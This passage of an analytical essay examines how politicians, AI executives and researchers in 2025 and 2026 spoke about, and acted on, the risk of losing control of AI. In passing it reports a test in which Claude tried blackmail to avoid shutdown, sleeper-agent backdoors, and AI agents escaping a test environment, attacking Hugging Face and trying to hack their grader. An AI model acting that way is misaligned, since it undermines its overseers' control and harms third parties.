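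Mowshowitz responded furiously. He called the speech suicidal, described American conduct at the summit as "cartoon villainy", and wrote that Vance was against trying to ensure that humans survive. The last charge is unfair, because a person can disbelieve in a danger without being in favour of it. Mowshowitz's criticism about jobs was stronger. Vance gave no reason to think that AI would never replace people, and Mowshowitz pointed out that translators were already losing work to it. He also granted that Vance was obviously clever and had changed his mind before when the facts changed.

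Vance said that established companies are often the ones demanding safety rules, and that governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies. Mowshowitz called this a lie, saying that the largest AI companies had opposed every relevant bill. Sam Altman's request for licensing in 2023 gives Vance's claim some support, but a general request to a committee commits a company to much less than backing a specific bill. Lobbying records would be better evidence of what the companies want than either man's account.

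A supporter who defended Vance the next day relied on the same suspicion. He argued that two billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, had funded most of the AI safety movement, and that the movement had shaped President Biden's policy. He said Bankman-Fried had also asked Congress for cryptocurrency rules that would have hurt his competitors. One of the supporter's readers replied that companies in many industries seek rules that burden their rivals. The supporter's account is a reason to check proposals for hidden favours, but who paid for a warning doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of European caution.

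Two heads of AI companies were much milder than Mowshowitz. Dario Amodei said he was pleased to have attended, but called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had signed the extinction statement, called the discussions "really useful" and mentioned the need to mitigate risks. Mowshowitz thought Hassabis's response was close to a very polite way of screaming that the house was on fire. Mowshowitz may be right, but an official who didn't already know Hassabis's views would think Hassabis was satisfied.

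Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name made the institute sound more like part of national defence, but it did not mean that Britain had stopped worrying about the worst case. The institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million project to fund research on aligning advanced AI.

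### The Action Plan's rhetoric and proposals

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan described AI as a race that America had to win, but also proposed research on controlling AI systems, tests for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders to prevent anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus.

Mowshowitz praised the proposals. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put much more weight on the rhetoric. After some discussion, Mowshowitz conceded that he should have stressed how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall policy, especially because everyone else's response had been so positive. Another commenter told him not to give in, saying that countless people were already commenting on the administration's language and that Mowshowitz was more useful when he explained what the plan told federal agencies to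 do and how they could do it well. The commenter argued that taking sides on the rhetoric would only make his message partisan.

The commenter gave good advice on how one writer should spend his time, but Habryka was right that the rhetoric mattered, because the plan was not a law. Agencies with limited staff had to decide which of its many proposals to carry out first, and opening the plan with talk of a race suggested which ones should take priority. By early summer 2026 the United States had still not made DNA screening mandatory. That is only weak evidence that the rhetoric had an effect, since governments are slow to adopt even cheap and uncontroversial rules. A better test would compare how many of the plan's safety proposals agencies had completed after a year with how many of its data centre and energy proposals they had completed.

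In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for federal AI law. Mowshowitz's *AI #161 Part 2* collected the reactions of leading Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said America could not let China win the AI race under any circumstances, Senator John Cornyn said the country must not lose it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted government to resist "the siren song of control". Mowshowitz did not disagree with Cruz's statement, which committed Cruz to nothing, but he thought the framework completely ignored the risks of the most advanced AI. If so, the administration's proposals had come to match its rhetoric, which supports Habryka's view.

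### A hearing about China

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on how to stay ahead of China in AI. In Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford calls it the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), partly justifies his enthusiasm.

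Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* in which, he said, the last humans fight "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said this nightmare should be a wake-up call for Congress. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people, and he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until we know it is safe. But he had moved straight from the film to China's push to dominate AGI, which he said would seek to "surveil and suppress us". An AI that Beijing controls is a different danger from one that nobody controls. Restricting chip exports might slow China's work on AGI, but it would do nothing about a system that escaped human control in California.

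Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He added that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention, which is the same test the missing mood critique applies. He then said that America had to win, and asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. He accepted that safety mattered, but his urgency was mainly about losing the race.

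Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. This assumes the country that builds a superintelligence will be able to control it.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, questioned that assumption. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and electricity, so she had to request the answer in writing. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, quotes a politician calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The words match Tokuda's,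 but in the transcript she says that a witness's testimony makes this clear. The shortened quotation omits that she was describing his view, though she seems to have agreed with it.

That witness was Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He distinguished a commercial race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. Yet he mostly asked for familiar measures, such as tighter control of chips, faster adoption of AI by the armed forces, and deregulation. For the second race, he proposed a classified programme to test for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with China.

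### An uneasy answer from Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also testified. Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked him about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Dunn said.

Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Americans would know about such behaviour in American models, he said, but not in Chinese ones. Publishing the results of a safety test reveals a problem but doesn't fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark replied that developers can plant a "sleeper agent" in an AI system, meaning a hidden behaviour that is set off by a trigger word and is very hard to find. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

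Elsewhere in the hearing, Clark sounded more worried. He said it was hard to emphasise enough how little time there was to act, and he expected very powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. He told Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. But when Moran asked what the most important thing was that America was failing to do, Clark named electricity first, then computing power, and then the government's ability to set standards for safety and security.

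Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require independent third-party checks. Clark said it was too early to decide, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own timetable, that could leave as little as six months to pass a law before powerful AI arrived. Clark seems a better target for the critique than any of the politicians. Unlike Dunn, he already believed the danger was serious and close, and he reassured a legislator who had asked him directly whether to worry.

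*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer, treats the hearing as part of a wider change. It cites similar warnings that month from the Democrats Pete Buttigieg and Chris Murphy, but also notes that Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that measure. Some opponents had spoken of disaster, and one politician quoted on the book's website refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Others only wanted states to keep their powers, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators feared AI.

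### Sanders and the Canadian committee

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, first reported other people's fears about AI and later stated the danger himself. In the summer of 2025 he spoke of "very, very knowledgeable people" who worried that humans would be unable to control AI, and called this the doomsday scenario. At that point he attributed the claim to experts, as Sunak and von der Leyen had in 2023.

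In March 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the building and upgrading of data centres in the United States and ban the export of American AI chips. When a reporter asked whether this would help China, Sanders said that in a sane world American and Chinese leaders would work together to avoid creating a technology that could "perhaps destroy humanity", and that some fairly senior Chinese scientists shared this worry. Ocasio-Cortez answered the same question by talking about protections for workers and companies supplying their own energy.

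Sanders's bill to halt data centres is strong, but his main argument for it was that AI must benefit working families instead of billionaires. The halt could slow the training of more capable models whatever its purpose. But if Congress passed the worker protections he wanted, he would need another reason to keep the halt, and the risk of extinction would be as high as before.

Mowshowitz admired Sanders for noticing that AI might kill everyone and trying to do something about it, but he thought much of Sanders's worldview was badly flawed and opposed the bill. He argued that if Congress needs to pass safeguards, senators should propose them rather than a ban that lasts until somebody else does. This is a good objection to the bill as written. In September 2026 Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes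 as a first for a prominent American politician.

Connor Leahy, who had accused other experts in 2023 of hiding their wish for a halt, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that the most important thing was to "fully arrest the development of truly superintelligent, dangerous AI", according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. He said that companies openly advertised superintelligence as their goal and that their researchers bragged about it at parties. He wanted governments first to acknowledge the risk, which would help to stigmatise the work, then to prevent superintelligence at home and abroad, and only then to regulate AI technologies with both civilian and dangerous uses.

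Leahy met the standard he had set for other experts by asking for the measure he believed was necessary. His answer was also orderly, setting out two steps. Control AI, the campaign group close to him, had helped bring about the Canadian hearings with a single employee, who also persuaded members of several parties to sign a public statement. Getting a blunt warning onto the parliamentary record therefore took surprisingly little money, though that doesn't show whether the members believed it.

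### How many members of Congress have spoken

In early summer 2026, the head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk reported that 40 current members of Congress, about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. He said the number had risen from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling roughly every five and a half months. The figure appears to come from a tracker kept by Beall's organisation, the AI Policy Network, which wants Congress to take the subject seriously.

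The growth rate does not fit the starting point. If "a handful" means four, the number had doubled a little more than three times in about forty months, or roughly once a year. Doubling every five and a half months would have increased it more than a hundredfold over the same period. The faster rate could apply only to a recent burst of growth.

The bar for being counted is also low, since a single mention of AGI is enough. The think tank's head thought that the 40 had reached only the first stages of understanding and that about three members had gone much further. He named Sanders and two sponsors of a bill on testing, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

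A rival count, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, and separately identified those concerned about safety. It put Sanders, Blumenthal and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, in both groups. Two Republicans, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, took AGI seriously but worried only about losing a race to China. By this standard, Torres's remarks at the hearing would also show belief in AGI but no sign of fear. Counting such members among those who fear loss of control would exaggerate how alarmed Congress is.

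The number of members who have spoken about the subject can also rise while people talk about it less. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released the podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, whose introduction describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. When House members met that year to discuss AI, they asked about sexual deepfakes, data centres' energy use, and civil servants who put sensitive information into chatbots.

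The head of the French think tank also said that policymakers still had a missing mood. By then, officials had reacted to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, but he complained that the American response was fragile and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. He estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international meetings had never had a conversation about superintelligence. If he is right, the phrase "missing mood" doesn't fit those policymakers, because they have never considered the belief that should prompt the mood.

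He had found a clearer case among the advocates. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no risks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. His own organisation refused to sign and sent a blunter one, although it had earlier removed the risks page from its own website. This is better evidence than most that moderate language hides its writers' beliefs, because it comes from someone who nearly took part.

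### Belief, tone and proposals

| Speaker | What they said they believed | Tone | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, February 2025 | AI is an opportunity | cheerful and combative | less regulation |
| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | AI could escape control, and China could dominate through it | alarmed | no release of AI until we know it is safe |
| Johnson, June 2025 | losing the race could cause a global crisis | openly frightened | winning, without too much delay for safety |
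| Moulton, June 2025 | AI could be very dangerous at the extremes | calm | an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions |
| Tokuda, June 2025 | any state might lose control of its AI | grave | more support for agencies that set standards and defend networks |
| Sanders, March 2026 | AI could "perhaps destroy humanity" | alarmed | a halt on data centres and talks with China |
| Leahy, as a witness in Canada | superintelligence is too dangerous to build | blunt and orderly | a halt to its development |

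The proposals depended more on what the speakers feared than on how frightened they sounded. Johnson used the most frightened language at the hearing, but he worried that safety might make America lose the race. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke calmly about weapons and civilian casualties and suggested an international agreement, which would be much harder to achieve than anything Johnson asked for. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, has a dry title, but it would require developers to have their most advanced systems tested for loss of control before release and penalise those who refused.

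Speakers who said people might lose control of AI usually proposed stronger limits on it. Sanders and Leahy are the clearest examples, and Tokuda is an exception. But these are a few prominent speakers, not a sample of legislators, and most of the Americans among them belonged to the minority. Politicians in opposition can propose drastic bills knowing they won't have to carry them out, whereas Vance was speaking for a government that would have to live with its policies. Hawley's case is more informative, because he proposed mandatory tests while his own party's administration was moving towards less regulation.

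None of these politicians seems to have clearly suffered politically for speaking about extinction or loss of control. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned about superintelligence in a 2007 speech and was still in Congress when he held up Soares and Yudkowsky's book at a hearing and recommended it. Sanders won re-election in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030. Voters may also share the fear but give it low priority. In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction, but only about 1% name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, so raising the subject neither loses nor gains a politician many votes.

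The AI industry was more willing than voters to punish politicians. By March 2026, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen was paying for advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores was known for detailed proposals on AI rather than talk of doom. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the campaign against Bores pointless and described him as informed, credible and much more reasonable than whoever would come after him.

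Mowshowitz thought the spending was backfiring in the race, since Vanity Fair would not have interviewed Bores without the attacks. But he believed its main purpose was to scare other politicians. If so, Bores's result can't show whether the spending worked. It would have worked on legislators who decided not to sponsor a bill, and the counts of members who have spoken don't include them.

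## Warnings from inside the companies and the political response, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The attack did little damage, but it alarmed people who build such systems. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were developing AI too fast, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

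Until then, most critics of calm language had to guess what researchers felt from how they spoke. Over the next two months, people inside the companies described their own feelings.

### The employees' letter

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet and did not mention extinction.

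In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called the letter's wording masterful, although he would have been more explicit about the danger. He thought the drafters had said about as much as they could without losing signatures. People could sign regardless of how they viewed the risk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz also believed that many of the signatories were terrified, which a reader who didn't know them could hardly have guessed from a request for "technical and governance tools".

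Six weeks later, Samuel Marks, a signatory and safety researcher at Anthropic, went further than the letter. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and work out how to build AI more safely, and that this had been the intent of the letter. This is some of the best evidence for the complaint that moderate policy language hides what its writers believe, because the same person signed the mild version and later stated the strong one. But Marks could not speak for all 1,224 signatories, some of whom may have wanted only the option of a slowdown.

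Despite the request's mild wording, some journalists and opponents took it for a larger one. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) presented it in the headline as a call for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz complained that many opponents also ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and doing it. Leahy and Alfour had feared instead that people would take a modest request at face value.

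### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the thread.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He expected AI systems to be able to hack anything soon, and to acquire real power and resources. He said that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same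 people express fear in private.

Coxon then discussed why people at the companies continue. He thought many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought those at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that no private company should take. He was hopeful about coordination because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He said preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by urging researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of quietly continuing their work.

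Coxon qualified his warning by telling CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also gave an earlier date, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that companies would cut corners as the race tightened, so his resignation was a protest against a strategy and did not expose hidden wrongdoing.

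Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the same night that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Like Coxon, he thought the risk from present models was low.

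Marks also wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. Their plan, insofar as they have one, he said, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment training to align the next one better than people can align today's.

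Hubinger did not quite confirm Coxon's date, because his figure covered ten years, while Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, a little over three years away, and gave no probability. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, conflated the two and reported that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% "this decade", which makes the warning much more urgent.

### What the insiders added

Muehlhauser wondered in 2021 whether researchers who calmly gave high estimates believed them. Coxon's answer differs by company. His remark about OpenAI is close to Muehlhauser's suspicion that people can state a belief without taking it in. His remarks about Anthropic suggest that people there fully hold the belief but tone it down in public. If so, their calm is a professional manner, and listeners would be wrong to take it as a sign of doubt.

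A direct report of what they say in private is therefore much better evidence than their tone, if the reporter is honest and the people he heard are typical.

Coxon's honesty is fairly easy to defend. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He was two months short, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and few people would give up such shares to spread a story they did not believe. But giving them up doesn't show that he observed the company accurately. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, he named none of the executives who had expressed fear to him, and worried people may have confided in him because he was worried too.

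One employee wrote in an Anthropic group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and another wrote that he had said what they had all been saying. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees at several companies and found similar reactions at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six said that some workers were now urging executives to pause. These accounts make it unlikely that Coxon invented the private fear, but they do not show how common it is. AI Impacts had thought that its surveys included too few researchers from the leading companies. An anonymous poll of those companies' staff would fill the gap, and could ask staff for their probability of extinction and whether they would state it to a journalist.

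Such a poll could also test Marks's claim about senior employees. Senior staff may worry more because they see more of what unreleased models can do. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have always emphasised safety, so its most senior people may have been the most worried from the start. If the pattern also appeared at a company founded for other reasons, such as Meta, the first explanation would be more convincing.

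### Doubts about the warning

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that some critics thought the companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite rules that would protect them from new competitors. This charge does not fit Coxon, who lost shares. It has more force against Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be a strange way to attract them. Axios took the warnings seriously but conceded that outsiders could not validate them.

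The computer scientist Cal Newport was less shocked by Coxon than by the colleagues who agreed with him. In the headline of his reply, Newport accused Anthropic of having just threatened to kill billions of people. Hubinger left little doubt about what he believed, but Newport's reaction shows that a plain statement of the danger can sound like a threat when the speaker still works for a company building the technology.

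Newport also remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer was wrong about the date, and Coxon took a similar risk by naming the end of 2027. If nothing has gone out of control by then, people will cite him as another person whose prediction failed. Hubinger's 10% estimate is much harder to discredit this way, because someone who began by giving equal credence to it and to a sceptic's near-zero estimate should still give Hubinger's about 47% after ten quiet years.

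A column in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for not answering the most essential question. For most people who saw his posts, that question was probably what they could do about the danger. He asked only researchers at AI companies to do anything specific. The experiments on fear appeals suggest that this was a missed opportunity, since messages about a threat work better when they tell people how to respond.

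The thread nevertheless had 169 million views by 13 September, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Axios had heard similar warnings from Amodei and others for years, but wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that this time "the tone and timing struck a nerve". Soares would credit the tone. But Coxon also wrote two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when the public already worried about jobs and data centres, and the head of alignment science at his own company backed him within hours. Nobody can separate these causes in a single case, and the number of views is weak evidence of how many people changed their minds.

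### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. The essay opens with the diseases that AI could cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He then calls the risks serious and says that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable.

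Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that later systems could do worse.

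His plan has three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

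Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. Amodei stressed that his plan did not mean halting training or technical progress.

| | Danger described | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control AI | tools for a future slowdown |
| Coxon, September | AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade | coordination, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
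| Marks, September | extinction, possibly within a few years | a slowdown, as he explained the letter |
| Amodei, September | a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, with worse damage later | slower progress, evaluators inside companies, and agreements between countries |

Amodei's case is milder in tone than his employees' posts, and the danger he describes most fully is a wrecked internet. But he asked for more than the signatories of the July letter had, since he wanted slower progress now and they had asked only for the means to slow it. Only someone who judged the four by tone rather than by their requests would have ranked him among the least worried. According to paddo, he also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

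Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning later ones, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research, but he also says that more time for public debate would be good, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that laws take time to pass while AI advances quickly. Governments could have used the extra years from a 2023 pause to write those laws, even though the models were weak.

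Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Hassabis also supported the effort. Musk endorsed it, but expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

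### Governments that reject the danger and governments that stay calm

Amodei could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but the companies needed the government's help to slow down together. They feared that an agreement among themselves would break competition law, and each worried about losing ground to Chinese developers. President Trump refused to help. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Vienas iš dirbtinio intelekto kūrėjų*, an article on the Lithuanian news site diena.lt, reports that he also dismissed the warnings about AI as a lie.

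Trump rejects the belief that would call for alarm, so the "missing mood" critique does not apply to him. But he acted more cautiously than he spoke. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His support for outside audits is only weak evidence of private concern, because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so he risked little by signing it.

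China's leaders also objected to Amodei's proposal. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. They were questioning Amodei's motives more than denying that AI is dangerous, and his essay had given them grounds by combining talk of global coordination with support for tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. In September, the US and Chinese governments nevertheless took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Rivals can use a hotline without agreeing on how likely extinction is, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.

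Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in 2023 that the threats from AI were very real. In the autumn of 2026 she said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts to set limits. This is a calm response from someone who accepts that the danger is serious, and it leaves the companies to decide where the limits should be. It is fair to ask whether it matches her 2023 warning. In the news article that reported her plan, Bengio compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for treaties and institutions to govern it.

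Several members of Congress sounded more alarmed the day after Coxon's posts. Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, renewed his push for a way to switch off dangerous AI. Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Representative Don Beyer hoped the warnings would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly.

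These four were all likely to be receptive. Senator Ted Cruz's response is more informative, because in March he had said that America could not let China win the AI race under any circumstances. He now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary. The remark doesn't commit him to a particular law, and OpenAI's escaped agents had unsettled Washington before Coxon wrote. A vote for mandatory testing would be much stronger evidence that Cruz had changed his mind.

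### The Security Council and Bengio's letter

In late September, Altman, Amodei and Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on the recent incidents. Bengio later wrote that the two company heads had given speeches very similar to his own. He is one of the most prominent critics of their companies, so the similarity shows how little the two sides' public statements now differed. In 2023, by contrast, Altman had let a senator mistake his warning about a threat to human existence for a worry about jobs.

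The remaining disagreement was about conduct. In an open letter to AI company employees, which Transformer published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) quoted Altman's statement to the council that "we have a choice in front of us". He answered that the heads of the big companies were not acting like "leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He argued that they had often spoken about the danger but done too little about it, and had continued to race towards AI that improves itself.

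Muehlhauser had asked whether researchers believed in the danger. Bengio, judging beliefs by behaviour, granted that company heads had talked about the danger for years but doubted whether they believed they could stop. He quoted Coxon's description of his former colleagues, who had an "atmosphere of almost resignation" and tried to do their own work safely because they thought the race would go on regardless. Such fatalism would explain how someone can be sincere, frightened and calm at once. One of Muehlhauser's readers had described the same thing in himself five years earlier.

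Bengio also explained why he had stayed calm. For a long time he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this. His case shows that a researcher's calm can be sincere without being well informed. His doubts about the danger were sincere, but by his own account he held them partly because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

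Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies, though he admitted that there were real reasons to stay, since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. Marks had written in September that he worked at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. The departure of safety researchers would slow the race if they mainly help the company ship its next model sooner, as Bengio suspects, but it would make later models more dangerous if they find faults that nobody else would look for.

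Bengio has a stake in this advice. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. But an alternative employer makes the advice more useful to a researcher who feels that leaving would be pointless, because it gives them something to do besides resign.

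### What had changed by December

Some companies changed their behaviour. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Transformer's Jasper Jackson thought the decision looked right but argued that it should not have been OpenAI's to make. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to set up a body to write common standards.

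Coxon's influence on this is harder to judge. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing how to pace AI for weeks before Amodei's essay, and Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over several months. The employees' letter came six weeks before Coxon resigned. His posts may have affected when the company heads spoke and how many politicians listened, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more likely cause of the change in policy. If so, people responded to both calm and alarmed language after AI agents had done something frightening, and the events of these months do not show that alarmed language works better.

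On 13 October, Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on a letter whose signatories also wanted companies to disclose AI security breaches. Disclosure would be much easier to achieve than an international regulator, and it would give outsiders evidence to check the insiders' fears against.

Binding rules were slower to come. At the end of November, Amodei was still suggesting "an early outline" of possible American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A legal speed limit would constrain AI companies far more than the voluntary accord does. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the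 benefits, the threat from authoritarian states, and his belief that people can build AI safely. He wrote that people could make the risks very small if they made the right choices.

Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This is compatible with Amodei's statement, since a problem can be soluble without anyone being close to solving it. But a legislator who read only Amodei's statement would probably be much less worried than one who read only Hubinger's.

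Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was most frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the assurance that all will be well if everyone does their job. He complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Brodeur and colleagues' finding about hopeful messages applies here, the opening may also weaken support for Amodei's own proposals.
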